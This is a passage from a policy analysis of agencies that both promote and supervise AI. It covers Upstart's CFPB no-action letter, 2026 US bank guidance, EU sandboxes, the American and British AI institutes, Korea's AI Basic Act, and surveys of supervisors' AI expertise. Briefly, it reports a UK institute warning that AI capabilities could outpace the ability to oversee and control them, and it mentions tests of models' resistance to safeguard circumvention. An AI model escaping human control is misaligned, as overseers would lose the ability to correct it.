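### The no-action letter to Upstart

Promoting and policing AI overlapped more directly in the case of Upstart, an American company whose AI model decides on and prices loans for its partner banks. The model used information such as education and work history as well as credit records. This created a legal risk, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending and education can be a proxy for race.

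In September 2017 the CFPB gave Upstart a no-action letter, a statement that it did not intend to act against the company over a specified legal matter. According to Manatt's *New From the CFPB*, it was the CFPB's first such letter since announcing Project Catalyst, a programme to encourage products that help consumers. The letter lasted three years and required Upstart to send the CFPB regular data on its lending and compliance, which would also help the CFPB understand how alternative data affects credit decisions (PYMNTS, *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter To Upstart Network*).

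In 2019 the CFPB published results in which Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, with an average interest rate 16% lower on approved loans. Upstart did the analysis itself, under a plan agreed with the CFPB, and the fairness tests compared its model with the traditional one. A new model can pass such a test if it is no worse than a traditional model that was already unfair.

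In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart quoted a higher price to a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, than to an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. The CFPB nevertheless issued a second letter that November. Upstart also agreed to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, examine its lending, and in 2021 the firm reported that the model approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates than white applicants. By then Upstart's lending was far beyond the scale of a test. According to the CFPB, its partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion in 2021.

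The second letter required Upstart to notify the CFPB before significantly changing the model. On 13 April 2022 Upstart told the CFPB that it wanted to add many variables, and the CFPB asked for more time to check them. Upstart then applied to shorten the letter's term to end on 30 May, according to the Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022). Upstart said it had to keep its models accurate while the economy was changing quickly, as Orrick's *CFPB grants financial services company's request to end no action letter* (2022) reports. The CFPB treated the application as a request to end the letter and ended it on 8 June. Its order also addressed the risk that the public could misread the letter.

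Both sides had a point. A lending model that cannot be updated as interest rates and unemployment change will misjudge borrowers, and a regulator that approves new variables without checking them gains little from requiring notice. They disagreed about how quickly changes should be reviewed, and the company could end the dispute by leaving the scheme. Any scheme that offers favourable treatment in return for information has this weakness, because a firm will keep sharing only while the treatment is worth more to it than the inconvenience of being checked.

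When the letter ended, the CFPB could again bring a discrimination case over Upstart's model, but it no longer received advance notice of changes. Examiners would have to ask about new variables. Whether applicants were better protected therefore depends on how often the CFPB examined Upstart afterwards, which the order did not settle.

The CFPB renewed Upstart's no-action letter under an appointee of President Trump and ended it under an appointee of President Biden, so this doesn't look like a case of an agency loyal to a favoured firm. The later leadership described the letter as immunising Upstart against charges, and in September 2022 it withdrew the whole no-action letter policy. Staff who had spent five years learning how Upstart's model worked may still have been useful to examiners, but the CFPB published no account of whether they were.

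### American guidance in 2026

American regulators have since relied more on discussion and guidance than on schemes for individual firms. The Treasury's AI Innovation Series brings officials together with banks and technology companies at roundtables held through the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. At the cybersecurity roundtable on 27 April 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, explained why the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC had left generative AI and AI agents out of their revised guidance on model risk ten days earlier.

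In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026) argued that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its intended purpose. She said that new and fast-changing technology may need a different approach, and that other risk management practices could support AI while encouraging innovation. She also asked whether regulators had "successfully implemented a pro-innovation mindset". She addressed safety too, devoting much of the speech to Anthropic's Mythos, an AI model that finds weaknesses in software and could help attackers as much as defenders.

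The change is limited for lending. A conventional machine learning model that predicts defaults still falls within the guidance, but an AI agent that interviews an applicant, gathers documents and recommends a decision does not. The agencies also cancelled older documents, including the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. The new guidance is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that it generally does not apply to smaller banks unless their models expose them to significant risk.

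Bowman's argument about speed is reasonable for detailed rules, which might be out of date within months. It is weaker for general principles, such as testing a system before using it on customers, because these do not depend on how the system works. Examiners need help most where a technology is new, because they have no earlier cases to compare it with. In American Banker, the opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complained that bankers would have to sort out the problems of AI agents themselves, while another, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, replied, in effect, that banks' ordinary duties to manage risk still covered these systems.

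Despite the gap, regulators were raising AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that their examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A week later state attorneys general were urging Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

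On 4 November the OCC filled much of the gap for its own staff. Its framework uses the term "super intelligence", which President Trump had ordered federal agencies to use for AI. OCC (2026) gives examiners 16 topics to consider, from human oversight to testing and suppliers, and tells them to judge a system by the harm it could do rather than how advanced it is. A simple program that can send payments may be riskier than a sophisticated one that drafts internal memos. The rule is sensible for generalist examiners, who can usually find out what a system is allowed to do more easily than how it works.

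In the same document, the OCC says it supports "reasonable adoption" of the technology. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and the framework creates no expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out. The framework helps examiners notice problems but does not change what they can do about them. For example, an OCC examiner who uses it to find that nobody has tested a bank's lending agent must still meet the agency's narrower new standard for formal findings. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to drop those limits because of AI-related cyber risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

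### International practices and European sandboxes

The Financial Stability Board assessed what AI means for financial stability in 2017 and again in 2024. In late 2025 Bowman, who chairs its committee on supervision, started work on sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI. The draft, published in June 2026, contains 12 practices. Four concern how a firm's board and managers govern AI, six cover an AI system from the first risk assessment through data, testing and human oversight, and two deal with cyber risks and outside suppliers. The draft covers generative AI and agents, which the American model risk guidance does not. Both are non-binding, and the FSB describes its draft as a menu that is not meant to influence which technologies firms adopt.

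The draft is addressed to firms, so it gives examiners at most a list of things a careful bank might do. In *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*, Bowman (2026) stressed that lower-risk uses should get lighter supervision, and said the final report would go to the American presidency of the G20 later in the year. Lighter supervision makes sense if the risk has been classified correctly, but often the bank itself will have classified it, and the examiner has to decide whether to check.

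The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. The deadline was originally August 2026, but EU legislators agreed during the year to give governments more time. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not face fines under the Act for breaches during the test, but it remains liable for any damage it causes.

When a company leaves an AI sandbox in the EU, the authority that ran the sandbox must write a report on the results, and the bodies that later check the product must take the report "positively into account". For banks' high-risk systems, which include models that judge whether people are creditworthy, the national financial supervisor will normally enforce the AI Act. The EU has therefore created a handover from sandbox to supervisor that the FCA's published steps lack. A report that describes a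 model's faults in detail would be valuable to an examiner, but the duty to read it positively could discourage the examiner from looking for other faults.

### What reaches the examiners

Innovation staff might pass on to supervisors knowledge about AI models, goodwill towards the firms they have helped, or very little. The available studies did not look inside the regulators, so the answer must be inferred from how the schemes work. Staff in the FCA's ordinary sandbox most likely pass on very little, because case officers and supervisors have different jobs and no published procedure connects them. AI Live Testing is more likely to pass on knowledge, because the FCA set out to learn from it and FCA data scientists take part.

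However, supervisors will learn mostly about how careful firms test AI. Barclays and UBS volunteered, had their plans reviewed in advance and knew that the FCA was watching. Their tests will give supervisors a useful standard of comparison. Supervisors will learn much less about a lender that bought a cheap model and never tested it, even though that lender is more likely to harm its customers.

Examiners' leniency toward former sandbox firms is hard to detect because it can look like the sandbox is working. If examiners issue findings against 10 of 100 former sandbox firms and 20 of 100 similar firms that never took part, the sandbox may have made firms safer, or examiners may be going easy on firms that their colleagues chose and their agency has advertised. A second team could re-check a sample from both groups without knowing which firms had been in the sandbox. If it found serious faults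 at 10% of the sandbox firms, the lower rate would be due to the sandbox. If it found them at 20%, the first examiners would have missed or excused half of the faulty firms.

If AI Live Testing teaches supervisors anything general, then when they examine firms that never took part in the sandbox, they should start to ask better questions and find faults they used to miss. The FCA could test this in the evaluation it plans for early 2027 by having supervisors who worked on the scheme, and others who did not, examine the same unfamiliar model.

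## AI safety institutes whose remits have shifted

The United States and Britain both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and both governments have since changed their institute's name and duties. Neither institute can force a company to do anything. But both publish some of their test results and name the models they tested, whereas bank supervisors seldom make their findings public.

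### The American institute and its first change of name

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards and measurement agency. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, had described a programme focused on reducing the risks of models, with an emphasis on watermarking, which marks AI-made content so people can recognise it.

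Even then, the institute presented its role as broader than safety. In November 2024 it set up a national security testing taskforce with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* gives the aims as keeping America's lead in AI and stopping adversaries from misusing American technology.

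In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department called "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in the title of its announcement. Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, and said CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". CAISI was also to represent the country abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Its mission statement, as reproduced by the Longterm Wiki, also includes the goal of American "dominance" of international AI standards.

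CAISI's duty to oppose foreign regulation conflicts directly with its testing. If CAISI published a finding that an American model readily helps people plan cyberattacks, a European regulator could cite it to support a rule that CAISI would have to argue against. Working closely with developers might make CAISI's testers better at finding such faults, but CAISI would still have this reason to keep quiet about them.

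CAISI kept a narrower set of safety tasks, mainly on cybersecurity, biological risks and chemical weapons. Some of that work grew, and by May 2026 the taskforce on national security testing had members from more than ten agencies. CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI systems at the point of purchase. Promotion and safety work plausibly help each other in that agreement, because officials who want agencies to use AI need to know which systems work.

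In February 2026 two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a bill to write the centre into law. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists 17 functions, which range from safety work, such as examining safeguards against the use of AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, to listing occupations that need AI training and finding techniques "to promote the development of artificial intelligence". The centre would assess systems using only public information or what companies volunteered. The statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to rewrite the remit by press release, but it would also make the double mandate permanent. The centre receives $10 million a year, so an even split across the 17 functions would give each less than $600,000.

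### Lost directors and a line to the White House

The centre's director was fired within days of being hired in April 2026, and the replacement resigned a few months later, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In June the centre was reportedly ordered to stop publishing its evaluations, and by August members of Congress were asking why its reports on certain AI systems had stopped.

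In the autumn the centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre had dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, and the new name puts "advancing innovation" first.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (12 October 2026), citing The Information, reported that three senior CAISI officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, so White House involvement went back to roughly the time of the first director's dismissal. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated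 Press that the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others hope that CAISI will gain prominence, and perhaps money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support, though a developer may prefer one well-funded tester without legal powers to several regulators that have them.

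A direct line to the White House could strengthen or weaken CAISI's safety work. If its testers found that an unreleased model could help someone make a pathogen, the White House might get the release delayed within days. But an official who wanted the release to go ahead could use the same line to ask for a gentler summary of the findings, and outsiders would probably never learn of it. Staff might also soften the summary without being asked if they had already worked out what their leaders wanted to hear, as Federal Reserve examiners described doing before Silicon Valley Bank failed.

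The choice of managers doesn't show which is more likely. Cairncross's job is cyber defence, so an alarming finding about a model's hacking ability would be directly useful to him. But in the same month Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar, to coordinate efforts to keep America's lead in the technology. The centre's work may also have become more important since September, when companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pact. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor their compliance.

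### What the centre published

The best available check on these accounts is the list of posts that NIST keeps for the centre. The table shows the evaluations of particular models on that list. It also includes the American and British institutes' test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first of two they ran jointly in late 2024.

| Period | Model | Developer's country | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the UK | United States | November 2024 |
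| AI Safety Institute | OpenAI's o1, with the UK | United States | December 2024 |
| After the June 2025 renaming | Several DeepSeek models | China | September 2025 |
| After the June 2025 renaming | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Evaluated in April 2026 |
| After the reported June 2026 order | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | China | Completed 8 July 2026 |
| After the reported June 2026 order | Joint test with the UK, model not named in the list | Not stated | Listed between the two GLM models |
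| After the reported June 2026 order | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | China | After its release on 14 August 2026 |

The list contradicts the broadest version of the press account, that the centre has stopped publishing altogether. Tabbit (2026), a third-party summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment, gives the assessment's publication date as 17 July, after the reported order. NIST has also posted two drafts under the CAISSI name. One covers how to measure "uplift" (how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it), and the other covers how developers should prepare for and respond to incidents during training and testing.

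Timing may explain part of the contradiction. NIST is taking comments on the uplift draft until 22 February 2027, so it probably posted the draft in late 2026, perhaps after the Associated Press story of 8 November. The work on incidents had begun by May 2026, when *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) described it as a task from Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. An order about evaluations would not necessarily have affected guidance.

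The GLM assessments are harder to explain in this way. Perhaps the order covered only American models, or only unreleased ones, or lasted only a few weeks. The first possibility fits the table best, but the order cannot explain why every named model evaluated after June 2025 was Chinese. The centre's published evaluations had shifted away from American companies a year before anyone reported an order. The closest it came in that year to publishing a result on an American model was a September 2025 post about CAISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic, which described helping the companies find and fix security flaws.

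CAISI had ordinary reasons to publish on Chinese models. DeepSeek and Z.ai release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and test the models without the developer's permission. American companies mostly keep their weights private and give testers access to their models under agreements that may limit what the testers can publish. Trump's AI Action Plan also told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate. CAISI's focus on Chinese models in its publications therefore does not show that it was lenient with American companies in private.

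This leaves the public with lopsided information. ABC News contrasts the centre's work with that of the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the data so that buyers can compare makes. A hospital choosing between an American and a Chinese AI model could read a government report on the Chinese model's faults, but would learn about the American one mainly as a point of comparison.

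CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 does not seem to exaggerate the model's faults, as a body that promotes American AI might be tempted to do with a rival. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. In the full assessment, CAISI found that the model would help develop cyberattacks and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. CAISI also reported that it seemed to resist hijacking and attempts to get around its safeguards better than other Chinese open-weight models.

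Tests by the British AI Security Institute provide a partial check on CAISI's. According to Tabbit's summary, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier, in December 2025. The British institute tested only hacking ability and put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the leading closed models. The two institutes answer to different governments and ran their own tests, so the similar gaps are some evidence that CAISI's promotional role had not distorted its measurements, but they are not evidence about results it did not publish.

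### The British institute

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* set out a remit covering both safety and security, with a focus on the most advanced systems. The institute was to inform policy and supply technical tools for regulators, but it was not a regulator itself.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He still recognised the risk of losing control of AI, writing in a letter to Parliament that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The institute still lists risks from autonomous systems among its research subjects.

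Dropping bias from the institute's remit probably matters more to bank examiners than to anyone else in this dispute. An examiner who needs to know whether a lending model treats applicants unfairly now has less reason to expect help from the government's largest group of AI testers. The institute's safety work narrowed because the government chose which harms counted, not because of an American-style duty to enhance innovation.

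British ministers have nonetheless tied the AI Security Institute to growth. On the day of the renaming, the government announced a memorandum with Anthropic on using AI in public services. That July it signed another with OpenAI, covering investment, public services and the sharing of more technical information with the institute. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, presented the institute's evidence as a way to unlock AI's benefits for growth.

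For some time, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. When she gave up both full-time posts for personal reasons in September 2026 and became the institute's vice-chair, Narayan praised her for building up the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Someone who knows what the newest models can do could give ministers better advice on growth. But holding both posts left Leung less time for the institute and gave her reason to care how its findings would affect the growth policy.

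The AI Security Institute's published work has not visibly shrunk since the renaming. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems and covers cyber, chemical and biological abilities, among others. In June 2026 the institute released some of the software behind its evaluations and a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks. It has also published a study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people. Disclosure and persuasion reach well beyond what security usually means, so the new name only loosely describes the institute's work. However, the institute says that the sensitivity of its work prevents it from publishing all its methods and research aims, so outsiders cannot tell how its overall effort has shifted.

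The British institute's budget is much larger than CAISSI's. The Associated Press reports that the American budget is about an eighth of the British one, which implies that Britain spends about $80 million a year. The leading developers, however, are mostly American. In November 2026 the British government said its Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but it did not say how much would go to the institute.

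### Access that depends on goodwill

The institute has no legal right to test models, and more funding would not give it one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but say that it relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute* notes that companies do not have to act on the institute's findings either. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models but have objected that the British and American institutes use different tests.

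In September 2026 that goodwill failed for a while. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a report that the White House had asked developers to hold new models back from the British institute until American agencies finished their own reviews. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. The institute regained access after 17 days. On 12 October the government confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was testing the newest models after work with developers and the US government.

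A 17-day delay can be serious for pre-release testing. If a developer normally gave the institute three weeks with a model before release, testers would have four days left. They could still test the model after release, but any dangerous ability would already be available to customers.

The episode bears on both main arguments about promotion. British ministers had spent more than a year building friendly relations with Anthropic, partly through agreements to use its products, but those relations did not protect the institute's access once the US government intervened. The White House, however, got developers to withhold models without any law requiring it. That is the best evidence so far for the hope that CAISSI would gain influence by moving closer to the president, though here that influence reduced the total amount of independent testing.

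Dependence on companies also affects what outsiders can learn. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, told the prime minister in November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, according to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). In a letter published by UK Parliament, a committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still enough after a security incident involving OpenAI. The committee was also concerned that Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's plan for AI adoption, had taken a global lobbying role.

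Like Clifford, Rishi Sunak has moved between government and the technology industry. He founded the institute as prime minister and later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. In an advice letter published by the UK government, the committee that reviews such appointments concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward for decisions in office. It added that Sunak had introduced policies that could look beneficial to a company such as Anthropic. This does not suggest that institute staff soften their findings. But they work in a small field where the companies they test are among their most likely future employers, so the career incentives that economists describe for examiners probably apply to them too.

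### A public warning, and an uncertain home

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. Their letter appeared the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The directors reported that companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that on the present course "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was no reliable evidence these would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

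A government that wants AI to drive growth published its own testers' warning about AI. This suggests that an institute close to ministers need not stay quiet, but it is limited evidence because Burnham wanted the warning. He asked the institute to publish the letter and used it the same day to launch four principles for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. It would be a harder test of independence for the institute to write to ministers that a system they had just bought for the health service was unsafe.

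In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham announced a cabinet committee, which he would chair, to unlock AI's opportunities while managing it safely. He also offered the institute's help to other governments and to AI companies that want their models independently evaluated.

It is unclear which department the institute now answers to. Its website still describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), but in September Giacomelli (2026), in *After DSIT, Britain’s next AI test is sovereignty*, wrote as if DSIT no longer existed. The Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published Narayan’s (2026) October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. A press release on the same day came from the Cabinet Office, the institute, the National Cyber Security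 Centre and a department for digital affairs and culture.

The institute's most likely home is the Cabinet Office, which led that press release and announced Leung's new post. But making announcements does not prove formal control, and the institute has not changed its description of itself. The institute's location matters because a business department's main job is growth, so being in one would put it in a position closer to that of Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima. In the Cabinet Office, it would be close to the prime minister, with much the same prospects of influence and interference as CAISSI has at the White House.

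Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to promote British companies that test and certify AI by helping them become trusted providers. The government thinks this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They accept that politicians would have to decide deliberately to widen the institute's mandate, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. Promoting testers is safer than promoting developers, since testing firms profit from demand for scrutiny. But developers would often pay these firms, as the industrial plants in Gujarat paid their pollution auditors. An institute judged by the industry's growth would be slow to announce that a British testing firm had done careless work.

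### How much the changes can explain

Priorities shifted in both countries, and published output reflects some of that shift, but it is unclear whether the new mandates caused it. The table has only six named evaluations, and the two of American models came first. That would happen one time in 15 if the order were random. If the unnamed joint test was also of an American model, three of the seven evaluations would be of American models, and the two earliest would both be American one time in seven by chance. The order was not random, however, because CAISI could choose only among models that it had access to and was free to write about.

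Too much else changed at the same time to attribute the American institute's shift to its new name. A new president took office five months before the renaming, and his administration would probably have redirected the institute under any name. The institute's reports on Chinese models also came as more capable open-weight models appeared in China, which would have drawn the attention of an institute devoted solely to safety as well. Britain is a poor comparison because its institute changed its name only four months before the American one, has about eight times the money and has had steadier leadership. Any of these might explain its broader output.

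Secrecy is the biggest problem with the evidence. Suppose CAISSI tested 20 American models and five Chinese ones in a year and published four reports, all on Chinese models. Most of its safety work would be on American companies' models, but its public record would suggest the opposite. The record would look the same if it had tested only the Chinese models. The centre could resolve the uncertainty without revealing any findings by publishing each year how many models from each country it had tested and how many faults their developers had fixed.

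### South Korea's science ministry

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, makes the Ministry of Science and ICT responsible for both promoting AI and enforcing the Act's safety duties. The ministry is responsible for a national AI plan every three years and for supporting research, training data and data centres. The Act requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. Operators of "high-impact" systems, which include those that screen loan applicants, must manage risks, be able to explain results and keep people in charge.

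The ministry can demand documents, inspect a company and order it to correct a breach. It can also impose fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which would have little effect on a large company. An order to stop would have more effect, but it would also interrupt the AI adoption that the ministry exists to encourage.

The conflict also extends to particular firms. In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams, including ones led by Naver, SK Telecom and LG, for a state-backed project to build Korean AI models, and offered them computing power and other help. If one of those companies broke the Act, enforcement would fall to the same ministry that had picked it as a national champion. Korea's AI safety institute is also tied to the ministry, which funds the research institute that houses it.

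The ministry does have the advantages that supporters of combined agencies describe. It knows the developers, employs technical staff and can write guidance that helps careful companies comply. It immediately used its discretion to announce a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. The ministry may be protecting the industry it promotes, or it may be showing the patience that many regulators show when a law is new. A year without fines would be consistent with either explanation.

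Once the grace period ends, researchers could test whether the ministry's promotion role affects its enforcement by comparing how often it orders corrections at companies it has funded and at similar companies it has not. They could also compare oversight of lending, because Korea's separate financial regulators also oversee banks. If those regulators repeatedly found faults in lending models that the ministry had checked and accepted, the ministry's promotion role would be one plausible reason, and its inexperience in judging loans would be another.

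## Measuring supervisors' technical competence

Many financial supervisors doubt their own ability to judge AI. The *State of SupTech Report 2025*, published in December 2025, surveyed 148 supervisors ("suptech" is the software that supervisors use in their own work). According to Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for S&P Global, 56% of them reported limited capacity to supervise new technology, and 54% reported too little capability to assess AI tools and models. If the supervisors are right, mandates to promote AI may matter less than critics fear, because an examiner who cannot recognise a faulty lending model will pass it whatever the agency's goals are.

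A supervisor's opinion of its own skill is weak evidence, however. The table compares it with the alternatives.

| Kind of measure | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Number of AI specialists, their pay, unfilled posts, testing software | Whether staff use these resources to find faults |
| Self-report | An authority's survey answer that it lacks AI expertise | Faults that staff do not know they are missing |
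| Outside audit | An auditor's check of job descriptions and training plans | Usually the quality of examiners' judgements |
| Tested performance | The share of known faults that a team finds | Faults that the testers did not think of |

### What supervisors report about themselves

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) includes a second survey, which asked about the obstacles to monitoring firms' use of AI. Officials at 130 central banks and other regulators answered it online between October 2025 and January 2026.

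| Obstacle to monitoring firms' AI | Advanced economies (51 regulators) | Emerging and developing economies (79 regulators) |
|---|---|---|
| Limited internal expertise or resources | 57% | 75% |
| Insufficient AI technical expertise | 41% | 62% |
| Insufficient tools, infrastructure or data standards | 35% | 48% |
| No clear mandate or legal authority | 22% | 29% |
| Reluctant or unresponsive firms | 8% | 8% |

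Across both groups, 70 of the 130 regulators (54%) reported too little AI expertise. The *State of SupTech Report* found the same share, but the match is weaker confirmation than it seems because some authorities probably answered both surveys. The Cambridge SupTech Lab, which co-publishes that report, began at the same Cambridge centre. Both surveys also rely on voluntary answers. The Cambridge researchers warn that institutions more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond, in which case the true shortage of expertise is larger.

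Officials' answers may also understate or overstate their authority's competence. An authority that wants a bigger budget has reason to stress its shortages, and 79% of the Cambridge regulators named investment in supervisory tools, skills and test environments as a priority. An authority whose government wants it to lead on AI may prefer to sound capable.

The publishers have an interest too. The Cambridge SupTech Lab offers supervisors training and technical help, and its partner, Digital Transformation Solutions, owns a platform for government technology. This may help explain why the discussion of skills centres on supervisors' own use of AI, though it does not make the answers false. Only 2% of supervisors reported sustained use of generative AI, while 30% of financial firms said they had fully deployed it. Fernández and colleagues argue that supervisors who adopt AI slowly may be less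 able to assess it, though they accept that supervisors need not match firms' technology. But an examiner learns little about whether a lending model is unfair by using a chatbot to summarise documents.

Self-reports are least reliable for problems that nobody has looked for. Resch reports in *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems* that only 8.1% of authorities in the *State of SupTech Report* named algorithmic bias as an obstacle to using AI in their own work. Resch suggests that authorities may underreport such risks because they do not audit for them. In the Cambridge survey, half of the regulators ranked bias among the top risks of AI in finance, but only 5% collected data on it. A regulator without such data can report concern about bias but has little basis for judging how well its examiners detect it.

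### Counting staff and courses

Inputs such as staffing and training are easier to verify. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, had about 116 staff working mainly on crypto assets. The SEC had offered more than 500 courses on crypto and other financial technology between 2018 and mid-2023, and had advertised 40 posts that called for crypto skills. It had not updated its workforce plan, which expired in 2022. These counts are evidence of effort, but an agency could offer 500 courses and still have few people who can find a flaw in a trading system.

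Input measures are more useful as warnings. The thrift district that lost most of its supervision staff in the 1980s could not have supervised well, however able the remaining people were. In March 2026 the inspector general of the FDIC, the American deposit insurer, listed the agency's workforce and the effectiveness of its supervision among the agency's top challenges (FDIC OIG 2026). American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns* reports that the FDIC planned further cuts that year, including fewer examiners and targeted reviews for banks with $10 billion to $30 billion in assets. Such losses limit what examiners can check, even if nobody has measured how well they check it.

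Counting activity has the same weakness as counting staff. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine examination. Either agency could therefore truthfully report 100% coverage of AI. But examiners were mainly gathering facts, and they can discuss AI without testing a model.

The European Union's AI Act requires each country to give the authorities that enforce it enough permanently available staff with an "in-depth understanding of AI technologies", as well as knowledge of data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and the relevant standards. Governments must reassess these needs every year and report to the European Commission every two years on whether the authorities' money and staff are adequate. The first reports were due in August 2025.

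The requirement is unusually specific about what staff must know, but it does not make them demonstrate that knowledge. A government can comply by describing its employees' qualifications and declaring them sufficient. These reports may be more optimistic than the authorities' own survey answers, because a government that admits a shortage will have to pay to fix it.

### What auditors have checked

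Auditors have less reason than agencies to exaggerate or hide a skills shortage. GAO's *Financial Technology* (2023) examined the CFPB, the FDIC, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions. None of the five had systematically collected data on the technological skills of the staff who oversee financial technology, so GAO's auditors read 181 of their job descriptions. Only 18 listed knowledge of financial technology, and 13 listed knowledge of AI or machine learning.

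GAO also held 16 focus groups with 90 staff. Of the 85 who answered a poll, 31 said they knew about AI or machine learning. Among examiners, 18 of the 46 without management duties said so, as did 3 of the 17 managers. GAO warned that the results did not represent all staff, and a gap between such small groups could easily be due to chance. If the gap is real, some examiners who understand AI must persuade a manager who does not before a finding goes any further. Participants in 15 of the 16 groups described situations in which more technical skill would have helped them do their jobs.

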